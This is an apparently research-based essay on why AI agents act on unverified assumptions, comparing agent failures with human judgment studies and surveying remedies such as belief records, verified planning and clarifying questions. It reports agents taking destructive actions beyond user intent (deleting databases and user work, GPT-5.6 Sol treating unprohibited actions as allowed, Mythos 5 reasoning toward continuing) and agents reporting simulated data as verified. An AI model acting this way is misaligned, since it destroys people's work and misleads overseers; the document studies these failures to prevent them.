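Later models faced a harder version. After a long run, the agent has to undo its own changes and leave the user's in place. An agent that assumes everything in the folder is its own work will delete too much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained its agents on this task too, with simulated user work that nobody pointed out to them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the scores for four models:

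| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Undoes its own work perfectly | Preserves the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex's results are the most informative. OpenAI had trained it with the simulated user and had added instructions to its harness to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing. It did well on the simpler test but had the worst scores of the four models on the longer one. It had apparently learned to leave conflicting edits alone without learning to keep track of who had done which work. The later models did much better on the longer test, but OpenAI had trained its agents on similar tasks, so their scores don't show whether the caution extends to other kinds of shared systems.

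Agents do better when they can tell from the action itself that they should stop. In OpenAI's tests of agents that operate a computer, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 1.00 for getting the user's confirmation before financial transactions. An agent can easily recognize a payment, but it may find nothing in a file to show that it belongs to someone else.

Some of the progress in the first column also came from prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) discloses that the company had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be careful. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting users' data without relying on those instructions, while also making it more autonomous. The flagship version, Sol, scored 0.83 for avoidance, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same round of tests. When an agent also had to complete the task correctly, both scored 0.44. The combined score matters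 because an agent could score perfectly on avoidance by changing nothing, or on completion while ignoring the damage it caused.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 (Sol) went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) quotes an earlier OpenAI document on Sol's tendency to assume that an action was allowed unless somebody had explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it, which is a closed-world assumption about prohibitions. In OpenAI's simulations of internal use, the rate of destructive behavior was 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. Greater autonomy may therefore have worked against the training to protect other people's work. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data.

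These scores come from different models, which vary in much more than their practice environments. To test whether tidy practice makes agents careless, a researcher could train copies of one model on the same tasks, with another person's work present in none, a tenth or half of the tasks. Some copies would earn rewards only for finishing, while others would also lose reward for damage. The researcher would then test every copy on something new to all of them, such as an alert rule that several servers share. If tidy practice is a cause, the copies that had lost reward for damage should check more and do less harm, without refusing more of the harmless tasks. Running the same test on the model before any post-training would show how much of the tendency came from pretraining text. Until someone runs such an experiment, the effect of tidy practice on later caution is a hypothesis with a clear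 mechanism but only indirect support.

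## Whether people make the same mistake

People also act on guesses about things they haven't seen, even though they weren't trained in disposable containers. Grigorev made several such guesses on the night he lost his database. If people in general handle missing information the way agents do, some remedies that work on people may be worth trying on agents.

### "What you see is all there is"

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used the phrase "what you see is all there is" in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) for a habit of quick, intuitive judgment. People build the most coherent story they can from the information they have. Their confidence depends on how well the story fits together, and very little on how much information is missing.

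Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) give an everyday example in *The illusion of information adequacy*. A driver waits behind another car at a stop sign. The road looks clear but the car in front doesn't move, so the driver honks. Then a mother pushing a stroller comes into view. The driver had assumed that the person ahead was dawdling, which fitted everything visible from the second car.

Kahneman's idea is easy to confuse with availability, which he and Amos Tversky had described almost forty years earlier. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) defines it as judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words that begin with a given letter are easier to think of.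 Of the 152 people, 105 chose first place for most of the letters. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one repeat of this experiment, from 2016. Its roughly 2,900 participants made the same error on average, with an effect of half a standard deviation.

Availability can mislead people even when they have all the relevant information. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who then judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. By contrast, "what you see is all there is" describes a failure to allow for facts that someone has not seen or isn't considering.

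### When people know that something is missing

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978 about cars that won't start. They gave students a fault tree, a chart that sorts the ways something can fail into branches. The full chart had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". Two groups received charts with three of the six branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each heading, and the instructions acknowledged that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

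If a chart of car failures omits a branch, the failures in that branch belong under "all other problems". Students with the full chart attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students whose chart lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14.0% there. They assigned most of the difference to the branches still on the chart. For example, they attributed 43% of failures to the battery, compared with 26% among students with the full chart.

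| Who saw a shortened chart | Missing branches | "All other" should be | Their estimate | Share of the missing probability they moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, almost as insensitive as laypeople. But the last column shows that the mechanics moved more than twice as much of the missing probability as students with the same chart. This comparison is rough because only 13 other mechanics saw the full chart.

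A second study replicated the result with laypeople. It also found that people with a shortened chart thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. An agent that made this error would estimate a lower p for a deletion just because it had thought of fewer ways the deletion could go wrong.

The students might have had a good reason for their estimates. A reader can usually trust a chart's author to include the main causes, much as McCarthy's customer could expect the maker of a bird cage to include a top. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation by varying how credible the cover story was. They found that the main problem was availability, meaning that people failed to think of causes the chart left out, and that unclear categories added to the error. The students presumably knew that ignitions fail but didn't think of it, so the fault-tree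 result involves both of Kahneman's ideas.

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, made the missing information much harder to overlook. They gave 137 students summaries of six legal cases. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest after its manager called the police on him. Some students read both sides' arguments. Others read only one side's arguments or only the background. For every case, the researchers reminded this second group that the jurors had read more. Each student estimated how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true number.

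The arguments added no new facts to the background, so students could have guessed much of what the other side would argue, but they didn't allow for it enough. Those who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, and those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. The gap grew when another 203 students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video, with averages of 12.6 and 7.7.

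Students who had read one side also gave narrower ranges than those who had read both, 10.4 votes wide compared with 11.1. The video experiment produced a similar difference, 7.9 compared with 8.6. The differences are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment, but they go in the wrong direction, because someone who hasn't heard the other side has more to be unsure about. The students who had heard only one side were also no more accurate in their predictions.

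Brenner and colleagues, like Kahneman later, attribute this to the coherence of one-sided arguments, which agree with each other in a way that arguments from both sides don't. Brenner and colleagues cite an experiment by Oskamp in which people became more confident as they received more information that mostly agreed, although their accuracy hardly changed. In studies of baseball predictions, adding conflicting information usually made people less confident.

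In a later experiment, students were asked how seeing both sides would affect their confidence, and 60% of those who answered expected to be more confident. Most of them had the right principle, even though the earlier students' ranges didn't follow it. Similarly, an agent may be able to say that it hasn't checked and still delete the database.

### When nothing shows that facts are missing

Gehlbach and colleagues studied people who had no warning. They had 1,261 Americans read an article about a school that was running out of water and could either merge with another school or stay separate. A control group of 252 read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and the three arguments for only one side.

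People with half the facts and the control group rated their information equally adequate on a scale from 0 to 1 (difference 0.00, 95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.022). But which arguments they read strongly affected their advice. About 55% of the control group recommended merging, compared with roughly 88% of those who read only the case for it and 23% of those who read only the case against. People with half the facts were also more confident in their advice than the control group, at 0.71 compared with 0.65, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations.

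When some of the one-sided readers then read the missing arguments, their confidence fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.67. About two-thirds kept their original recommendation, but enough switched that the overall split matched the control group's. This suggests that most of the initial difference in advice came from missing facts. By contrast, supplying the facts did not stop Mythos 5 in the replays of the AISI incident.

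This experiment is weaker evidence of faulty reasoning than the one with the legal cases, because its readers had no way of knowing that the article left anything out. Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge this objection but think people are often in that position. Agents often are too, since a conversation may contain no hint that another team uses a storage volume. The study replicated an earlier one by the same team, but independent replications of it and of the legal experiments are hard to find.

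### How far the comparison holds

People and agents are both insensitive to missing information. The people in these experiments were no less confident when they had fewer facts, and the agents in UnderspecBench acted on most of the vaguest instructions. But the experiments measured estimates and confidence, while the benchmark measured actions. The participants also couldn't look anything up, so their answers don't show whether they would have checked before doing something harmful.

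A model's default assumptions come from text and reward, while a person also learns from direct experience. Text can still distort people's expectations. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers, which printed more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases, although diseases killed about 16 times as many people. In a related study, people judged accidents and diseases to be equally deadly. Newspapers may have caused this error, but Slovic and colleagues point out that public opinion also influences what newspapers cover.

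A person at work usually has local knowledge as well. Grigorev knew that his plan should create five or six resources, so a hundred looked wrong. The students knew only what they read about the legal cases, so they were closer to an agent's position than an experienced employee would be. The mechanics' better estimates suggest that experience helps, but only up to a point. Slovic and colleagues cite research showing that residents of flood plains tended to treat the losses from recent floods as the most they needed to worry about.

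People at work also bear some of the loss when they are wrong, but money did little to improve judgment in these experiments. Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy made no difference to their answers about letters. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people gave the odds that their answers to factual questions were correct. When they gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they were right only 81% of the time. Most participants in follow-up studies were willing to bet on such odds, and they lost money. Someone who deleted directories with the same confidence and accuracy would be wrong almost one time in five, while the earlier example allowed for one error in 2,880.

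Personal stakes may still help. A person who could lose a database has a reason to list its contents, which would prevent the mistake even if their estimate of p did not improve. Participants in the betting studies had no comparable way to check.

People don't always fill gaps with a convenient value. Brenner and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people often assume an unmentioned feature of a product or other option is below average, and so rate the option lower when its description is incomplete. A buyer who does this is being cautious, but could be wrong if the seller just forgot to mention the feature.

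### Tests on language models

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested overconfidence in general and found that people were about as accurate as the more advanced models but far less overconfident. Input from a model improved people's accuracy but more than doubled their overconfidence. An agent's user may likewise feel surer of a plan after reading the agent's explanation of it.

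*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that models were less overconfident on hard tasks when the prompt asked them to estimate their confidence without giving an answer. One possible reason is that an answer, once written, becomes part of a coherent story, but the result doesn't establish this.

These findings concern how confident models are in their answers, but don't show whether that confidence falls when a model has fewer facts. ClosureBench is closer to the legal experiments because its prompts stated when a record was incomplete. Some models still treated a claim's absence from an incomplete record as proof that it was false, but others did well, so language models don't inevitably ignore missing information.

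A researcher could test an agent by giving it a directory listing that stops halfway, with a notice in some runs that the listing is incomplete. Control runs would use the full listing. The researcher would then compare the agent's stated confidence and how often it deleted the directory. If the notice changed neither, the agent would be making much the same mistake as the students who knew they had read only one side. The cases should be new, since descriptions of the published experiments may be in the model's training data.

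### Remedies that work on people

In the legal experiments, asking students about the arguments they hadn't seen made their predictions less one-sided. Brenner and colleagues gave 149 students one side's arguments and asked half of them, before they predicted the vote, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. The gap between predictions from the plaintiff's side and the defendant's side was 7.1 votes among students who weren't asked and 2.7 among those who were. On average, the students who were asked expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, which suggests that the rest had neglected those arguments rather than assumed they were much weaker.

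Listing the missing branches also works, as the full fault tree shows. More generally, people usually judge a possibility more probable when its parts are spelled out, as Koehler, Brenner and Tversky describe in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*. But Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard may make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. An agent with a long list of remote dangers might therefore start checking everything.

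General instruction has helped less. After a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds, people still gave odds of at least 50 to 1 on about a third of their answers, and only 83% of those answers were correct. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest that people should list their remaining questions before judging a situation, but did not test this.

Park and colleagues tried something similar to listing the missing branches by having their harness show agents which neighboring cells they had not explored. Such changes to the harness reduced errors. This is easy on a grid because a program can work out which cells are unexplored. On a company's servers, somebody has to think of a possibility, such as another team using the volume, before it can be listed.

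Before each deletion, a harness could also prompt the agent with a version of Brenner and colleagues' question, asking what it expects to find where it hasn't looked. The AISI replays don't show whether this would help, because the researchers questioned separate copies of the model, and the copy that continued the task never had to answer. The students also had no stake in either side of a case, whereas Mythos 5's reasoning favored conclusions that let it continue. A model like that might answer with another convenient guess.

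## Whether a written record of known, assumed and unknown facts helps

An agent could keep a written record of which facts it has observed, which it has assumed and which it doesn't know. Most agents have only a log of commands, outputs and their own messages, which doesn't separate these three categories.

### How a guess becomes a fact

Suppose an agent clearing a disk writes early on, "The staging database is a test copy, so I'll remove it last." The harness labels this sentence as the model's own text and the contents of a configuration file as tool output. But a single message from the model often mixes what it observed with what it assumed, as when it repeats what a listing contained and adds what the files are probably for. An hour later, the sentence about the test copy is still in the text the model uses to choose its next step, with no note that the agent never checked it. If the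 harness has replaced the early log with a summary by then, even the labels may be gone.

According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), long tasks encourage agents to commit early to implicit assumptions and reuse them over many steps, which makes the agents less likely to question them later. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. In 25 runs, the original error was a fabrication, such as a fact no agent had looked up or a made-up file path. In 74 runs, agents kept and reused the wrong information.

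In 68 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, an agent checking the work noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents often made a new plan when they got stuck, but they typically changed the next action and kept the false belief behind it.

Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that recording the source of every stored fact, and rejecting facts without one, would have been the most direct fix for 20 of the runs, more than any other remedy. They didn't rerun the agents to test this, and a language model read and labeled the runs. In the largest group, 40 runs, the original error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information, and a better record of facts wouldn't obviously have prevented it.

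### Active Epistemic Control

*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes a planner that keeps observations and predictions apart. Its grounded store contains only facts that an observation supports, while its belief store contains predictions, each with an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. If a fact is in neither store, the planner treats it as unknown, not false.

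A language model first proposes several plans. For each plan it lists the preconditions, which are the facts the plan depends on, and whether each must be true or false. The planner then repeats four steps:

1. It chooses a precondition that is in neither store.
2. A predictor, also based on a language model, estimates the probability μ that the precondition is true and its own uncertainty σ about that estimate.
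3. If μ is close to 0.5, or σ is above a fixed threshold, the planner queries the environment and adds what it learns to the grounded store. Otherwise it writes the prediction in the belief store.
4. It drops every plan that needs the opposite value.

The loop ends when every precondition is in one of the stores, when no plans are left, or when the planner has reached its query limit. The planner then takes the best remaining plan and commits to it only if the grounded facts include or logically entail every precondition. It also checks that the steps fit together and reach the goal.

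Suppose an agent that has to free disk space is considering two plans. The first is to drop a database called `staging`, which requires that no customers use it. The second is to delete a folder called `build`, which requires that the folder hold only files a program can regenerate. The predictor gives a probability of 0.45 that customers use `staging`. This is too uncertain to rely on, so the planner reads the configuration file, learns that customers do use the database, and rejects the first plan. The predictor gives a probability of 0.97 that `build` holds only files a program can regenerate, so the planner records this as a prediction and keeps the second plan. But it can't commit to that plan, because it has not observed what is in the folder.

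Qu's procedure has no step for querying a precondition that the planner has already predicted. Unless another query settles it, the final check fails and the planner has to start again. Confident predictions therefore save queries mainly on plans that the agent rejects. If such a prediction is wrong, the agent may reject a workable plan, but it doesn't delete anything based on a guess.

The predictor is given only the grounded store, not its own earlier predictions. If it were given those too, it might guess that a database is a test copy, infer that nobody uses it, and then infer that its backups don't matter. Suppose each of five such guesses has a 90% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, but a predictor that treated its earlier guesses as facts would still give the last one a 90% chance.

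### What the bound guarantees

Let Q be the set of facts that the planner added to the grounded store after it started, and let ε(p) be the highest probability that the stored value of fact p is wrong. Qu proves that a plan to which the planner commits satisfies

Pr(plan is feasible) ≥ 1 − Σ ε(p), summed over all p in Q

The proof relies on the final check using only the grounded store, which never contains predictions. If the check itself is correct, the plan can fail only if at least one fact in Q is wrong, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the facts in Q.

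With five facts and a 1% error rate for each, the plan is feasible with probability at least 1 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.95. If the errors were independent, the chance that all five facts are right would be 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, so the bound is only slightly lower. The bound also holds when the errors are related, for example because one misread file produced several of them. With a hundred such facts, however, the bound is zero and therefore uninformative.

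The error rates are inputs to the theorem, and the 1% here is an example. The theorem also assumes that the facts known at the start are correct and that the final check never passes a bad plan. A plan is "feasible" if its preconditions hold and it reaches its stated goal. A plan to delete a folder containing someone's thesis can therefore be feasible if no precondition says that the folder must contain nothing anyone needs.

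### Results in simulated households

Qu tested the planner on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks, such as cooling an apple and putting it in the microwave, without knowing at the start where most things are. Across 134 test tasks, Active Epistemic Control had an average success rate of 98.7%, compared with 98.3% for WALL-E 2.0, an earlier agent that learns rules from its failures. Both figures match a simple average over the six types of task. The 0.4-point difference is negligible, since a single task is 0.75% of the total.

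The planner's success rate rose from 88% to about 98% after three or four rounds of learning from failed attempts. That learning may account for the high final score more than the two stores do. Qu provides a better test of the stores by removing the final check and letting the agent act on plans supported only by predictions. The failure rate then rose from 2% to 9%, and the average number of times the agent replanned doubled from three to six. Qu also describes a version that queries every missing fact, but the main results don't include it, so they don't show how many queries the predictions save.

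The paper reports results on a second benchmark, the simulated science laboratory ScienceWorld, although another part of it describes this test as planned, with results to come. With a small model, Llama 3 8B, the planner scored 61.36 on familiar kinds of task and 58.62 on unfamiliar ones. The best earlier method in the comparison, which predicts missing facts without checking them, scored 60.12 and 54.75. The gain was larger on unfamiliar tasks, as one would expect if checking matters most where predictions are least reliable, but Qu gives no margins of error.

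### Four other kinds of record

Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PABU*, train a model to keep a short record in place of the log. The record contains the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions already tried in that stage, the actions available, and any earlier observations the model chose to save. Jiang and colleagues say the record does not estimate how likely each possible state is, and it has no place for marking a fact as unknown. Across eight sets of tasks, their model succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier model. It did worse than that model on the two sets where the agent looks up weather and films.

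The ALFWorld experiments also separated the effect of the record from the effect of training. With the full log and ordinary training, the model succeeded 48.5% of the time. Improved training examples alone raised this to 84.5%, and replacing the log with the record raised it to 90.0%. The record therefore contributed 5.5 percentage points of the 41.5-point gain, although it also halved the amount of text the model had to read.

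Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, give the record to a separate program, which keeps a probability for each hidden state and applies the belief-update formula after every observation. The language model sees only these probabilities. In the game with a tiger behind one of two doors, GPT-4o chose the right door in 38 of 40 games. It chose correctly in 32 of 40 both when it saw only the latest observation and when it kept its beliefs as a paragraph of prose. In both of those versions it opened a door on its first turn in every game, whereas with the probabilities it usually listened first.

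In a larger game about attacking a computer network, with 64 possible states, the prose record had the highest average score, but the differences could be due to chance. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned to test an agent with an ordinary log but did not run that test, so they can't say whether their program does better than a log. The program also needs a correct description of how the environment behaves before it starts.

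EvoBelief (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) records the current situation and a lasting set of rules about what actions do. One rule it learned in ALFWorld is that a fridge cools an object only if the agent is holding the object and standing at the open fridge. A rule can guide the agent only after it has held in at least two episodes with at least two different objects. A success that the rule itself brought about doesn't count as independent evidence for it, which guards against the same kind of self-confirmation as Qu's restriction on the predictor. Program code, not the language model, does these checks.

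In *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025), the model rewrites a summary of its beliefs after each step and chooses its next action from the summary alone. The paper tested this on three leading models of the time, without special training, in five word games and conversations. Their success rates fell by up to 50%, 58% and 17% compared with using the full log. Some summaries contained reasoning errors, such as the assumption that a secret code couldn't repeat a digit, and others contained false claims about earlier turns. The models carried these errors forward, wasting turns, until a new observation contradicted them.

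Lidayan and colleagues then trained a small model with an extra reward for accurate summaries. In a puzzle about guessing a lock's code, it averaged 9.0 wrong guesses, compared with 9.7 for a model trained with the full log. In a programming task, it still did slightly worse than with the log but used 57% less memory.

The table gives the closest comparison with a plain log for each system:

| System | What it records | What updates it | Task | With a plain log | With the record |
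|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PABU | Stage of the task, actions tried, saved observations | The trained model | ALFWorld | 84.5% | 90.0% |
| Belief-State Engine | A probability for each hidden state | A separate program | Tiger game | Not tested | 95% |
| EvoBelief | Current situation, tested rules | Mostly program code | ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 76.9% |
| ABBEL | A summary of beliefs | The trained model | Python functions, tests passed | 51.9% | 47.9% |

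In the EvoBelief row, both agents could also look up what happened in earlier episodes. Scores from different papers are not comparable, even on the same game. An agent with an ordinary log succeeds 74% of the time in Qu's table but only 34–50% in the EvoBelief tests, which used different models and rules.

A shorter record can help just by removing clutter. Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *State Design Matters*, replaced the log with a summary of about 20 words and found that this could improve open models' play in several small games. The summary tended to help when it was accurate and contained the key information. A gain over a plain log therefore doesn't by itself show that separating facts from guesses helped. Qu's experiment without the final check is more direct evidence that the separation helps.

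### Questions nobody thought to list

A record covers only the questions somebody thought to include. For ALFWorld, Qu's planner tracks whether containers are open, where objects are, and whether they are clean, hot or cool, a list people chose for the benchmark. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) also uses possible states and update rules written by hand, and doesn't propose this as a method for larger environments. In the PocketOS incident, the missing question was whether production used the same storage volume.

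EvoBelief can form new hypotheses as it works, either when an outcome contradicts its prediction or when an unknown fact would change what it should do next. The first trigger comes too late if the unexpected outcome is the loss of a database, and the second requires the model to think of the unknown fact.

A developer could instead attach questions to commands. Before any deletion, for example, the harness might require the agent to check who else uses the object and when somebody last restored a backup of it. People would then write the questions once for each dangerous command, not once for each task. The list would still be incomplete, but the PocketOS agent would have had to look for other users of the volume.

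### Entries that go stale

An entry can be accurate when the agent writes it and wrong by the time the agent uses it. Suppose each of the five facts has a 1% chance of being wrong when the planner queries it, and a further 2% chance that somebody changes it before the plan runs. The error rate per fact rises to about 3%, and the guarantee from Qu's bound drops from 95% to 85%.

An agent can trace some of these changes if it records what each conclusion depends on. In an example from *PACMI* (2026), when an agent learns that a hotel has sold out for 10 January, the system looks for stored plans and recommendations that relied on the room and marks them as affected. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) reports that an agent that recorded the reasons for its verdicts was nearly as safe as one that rechecked everything, with 37% fewer checks. The method helped only to the extent that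 the agent had written those reasons down. In the DataTalks.Club incident, such a record could have linked the agent's conclusion about `terraform destroy` to the state file it later overwrote.

Recording dependencies doesn't help when a colleague changes the system from another computer and the agent receives no sign of it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues tested a version of this problem in MiniGrid, a game in which the agent has to unlock a door. After 20 episodes, they changed which key opened the door without telling the agent. EvoBelief kept trying the old key until the failures made it withdraw its rule, then experimented and learned the new rule. Its success rate went from 62% before the switch to 95% after it in one version of the game, from 78% to 82% in another, and from 83% to 78% in a third.

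EvoBelief recovered because trying the wrong key only wastes a few moves. An agent with an outdated belief about a production database might not discover its mistake until it has deleted the database. For such actions, the entry in its record needs an expiry time, or the agent needs to check again just before it acts. The description of EvoBelief acknowledges that real-world experiments can be irreversible and would need limits on risk or a person's approval.

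### Guesses entered as facts

Keeping two stores doesn't help if the model puts its guesses in the grounded one. Qu requires the part of the program that fills the grounded store to include only what an observation directly supports, and admits that consistent misreadings would undermine the planner. The false memories in ABBEL show that models do enter unsupported claims when they write the record themselves.

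Rewriting the record may not remove a false entry. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for the survival of wrong claims through repeated rewriting. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule can shape an agent's later runs, and how the agent then uses those runs as evidence when it writes its next set of rules.

Program code can prevent some of this by tying each entry to its source. In *CivicBench* (2026), which covers questions about public data, every assertion includes the file, field, time and step it came from, and conflicting assertions stay visible side by side. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a system that stores sourced facts and the agent's inferences in separate parts of memory, so an inference can't overwrite a fact.

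A program can easily check that a source exists, but not that the source supports the claim. An agent might record "`/tex` is empty" and cite the output of a plain `ls`, which leaves out hidden files. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes another case, in which a memory combines individually supported facts into a relation that nothing in the history established. For example, an agent could correctly record that a database is called `staging` and that a colleague mentioned deleting old staging data, and then record that the colleague wants this database deleted.

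A record is safer if it stores the command and its output rather than the model's interpretation, so that the model can interpret them again when it needs the answer. This also suggests keeping the full log available alongside the record. Lidayan and colleagues found that where the summary alone did much worse than the log, models generally did better with both.

An agent can have a correct record and still not use it, as the replays of the AISI incident showed. Qu's final check partly solves this problem by blocking any plan with an ungrounded precondition, even if the model would otherwise carry it out. But the check can't make an agent take into account a fact that isn't among the plan's preconditions.

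### From household games to file systems

Most of these results come from games with a few dozen objects and a fixed list of properties. In ALFWorld, only the agent moves objects, and each episode starts afresh. A mistake uses up some of the agent's 50 steps. The programming task in ABBEL is closer to real work, but the agent writes a function of at most 50 lines with a simulated user rather than changing a running system. In 92 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, no action touched a shared or outside system, so their findings also provide little evidence about lasting damage.

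These differences both raise and lower the value of a record. On a real file system the log is much longer and more cluttered, so a reliable list of what the agent has checked should be more useful. Commands such as `ls -a` and `terraform plan -destroy` also produce exact text that a program can store without interpreting it. But there are many more facts to track, other people change them, and a wrong entry can do far more harm.

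Unknown facts are also easier to check in a game. An ALFWorld agent that doesn't know whether the apple is in the fridge can open the fridge and look. An agent that doesn't know whether anyone still needs a folder called `old` can list the folder's files and check when somebody last opened them, but the answer may not be anywhere on the computer.

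## Whether asking the user fills the gap

When the answer isn't on the computer, an agent can ask the user. This helps only if the user knows the answer, which depends on what is missing.

### Three kinds of gap

An agent may not know what the user wants, which object the user means, or what state the environment is in. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline customer who asks for a later flight. Only the customer can say what "later" means, so an agent that looks up the flights and picks one may book the wrong flight. But asking the customer for the ticket number wastes their time, because the airline's system contains it.

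An agent often has to look up information before asking which object a user means. In an example from *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a user tells an agent to "return the shirt I bought last week". The agent finds several matching shirts in the order history, so it has to ask which one. If it had found only one, it would not have needed to ask.

Users may know no more than the agent about the state of the environment. *ACCORD* (2026) describes an agent that had to delete a payment card from a user's apps but deleted it from only one, assuming that no other app stored it. The user might not have remembered every app either, but the agent could have checked them all. Grigorev wrongly believed that his Terraform state was in remote storage, so he would have given a wrong answer if asked where it was.

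Li, Zhang and colleagues examined 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The missing information concerned the system or the company's rules in 89.1% of cases and the customer's wishes in 10.9%. These tasks come with a well-kept company database, so users may more often be the right source in other kinds of work.

A user can tell the agent what she wants, but she can't settle what other people want. If another team keeps its results in a database, her wish to delete the database doesn't give the agent that team's permission.

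### What a good question requires

To ask the user a good question, an agent has to notice that it is missing information, determine that none of its tools can provide it, and request a fact that would change what it does next.

Agents can fail to ask the user even when the gap is obvious. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports a test that replaced the task description with "xxxx". GPT-5.6 Sol could have asked what the task was, but it kept acting in 81.3% of its responses in a household game, 94.6% on a simulated shopping site and 36.7% in a simulated science laboratory. Some models acknowledged in their responses that the task was missing but acted anyway.

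Suppose a user tells an agent to "clear the old staging data", and the server has two databases, `staging_old` and `staging_2024`. The agent checks the logs and finds that a billing service wrote to `staging_old` yesterday, while nothing has written to `staging_2024` for a year. "Old" could refer to the name of the first database or the age of the data in the second, and no command can show which the user meant.

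Suppose a user asks an agent to clear the old staging data, and the agent finds both `staging_old` and `staging_2024`. Asking "Are you sure you want me to clear the old staging data?" would be useless, because if the user says yes, the agent still has two candidates. A useful question would be "The billing service wrote to `staging_old` yesterday, and nothing has written to `staging_2024` for a year. Which one should I clear?"

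The assume-or-check rule shows how much the better question reduces the expected loss. Suppose the agent is 60% sure that the user means `staging_2024`, and clearing the wrong database would waste eight hours of work. If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 hours, and asking "Are you sure?" doesn't reduce it. If the agent asks "Which one?" and the user answers correctly 95% of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 hours. The agent should therefore be willing to wait up to 2.8 hours for an answer.

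*CONTRA* (2026) applies a similar test to missing software requirements by looking for questions whose answers would change the program's behavior. With a limit of five questions, it was better than three other methods at selecting the necessary ones.

Li, Zhang and colleagues propose a numerical rule for choosing between asking and looking. A model lists K possible readings of the user's goal and estimates, for each reading k, a probability distribution pₖ over its next action. H measures the uncertainty in a distribution. It is 0 when one action is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. With p̄ for the average of the K distributions,

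disagreement between readings = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)
uncertainty within a reading = (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)

If the disagreement between readings is above a set threshold, the agent asks the user. Otherwise, it looks for more information if the uncertainty within a reading is too high, and acts if it isn't. In the staging example, one reading leads the agent to clear `staging_old` and the other to clear `staging_2024`. If the two readings are equally likely, the disagreement is 1 bit and the uncertainty within each reading is 0, so the agent asks. Suppose instead that the user has named `staging_old`, but a service may need it, so the agent is evenly split between clearing it and leaving it. The disagreement is then 0 and the uncertainty within the reading is 1 bit, so the agent looks for more information.

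But an agent that has never noticed `staging_2024` will find no disagreement, so it won't ask.

### QuestBench

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether models can identify the one missing fact that would settle a problem. It represents each problem as variables, constraints that link them, some known values and a target, y. A problem is underspecified if the constraints and known values don't determine y, and "1-sufficient" if learning one more value would determine it. In one example, Janet had x₀ eggs and ate x₁ of them, leaving y = x₀ − x₁. If the problem states only that x₁ = 1, the model should ask for x₀.

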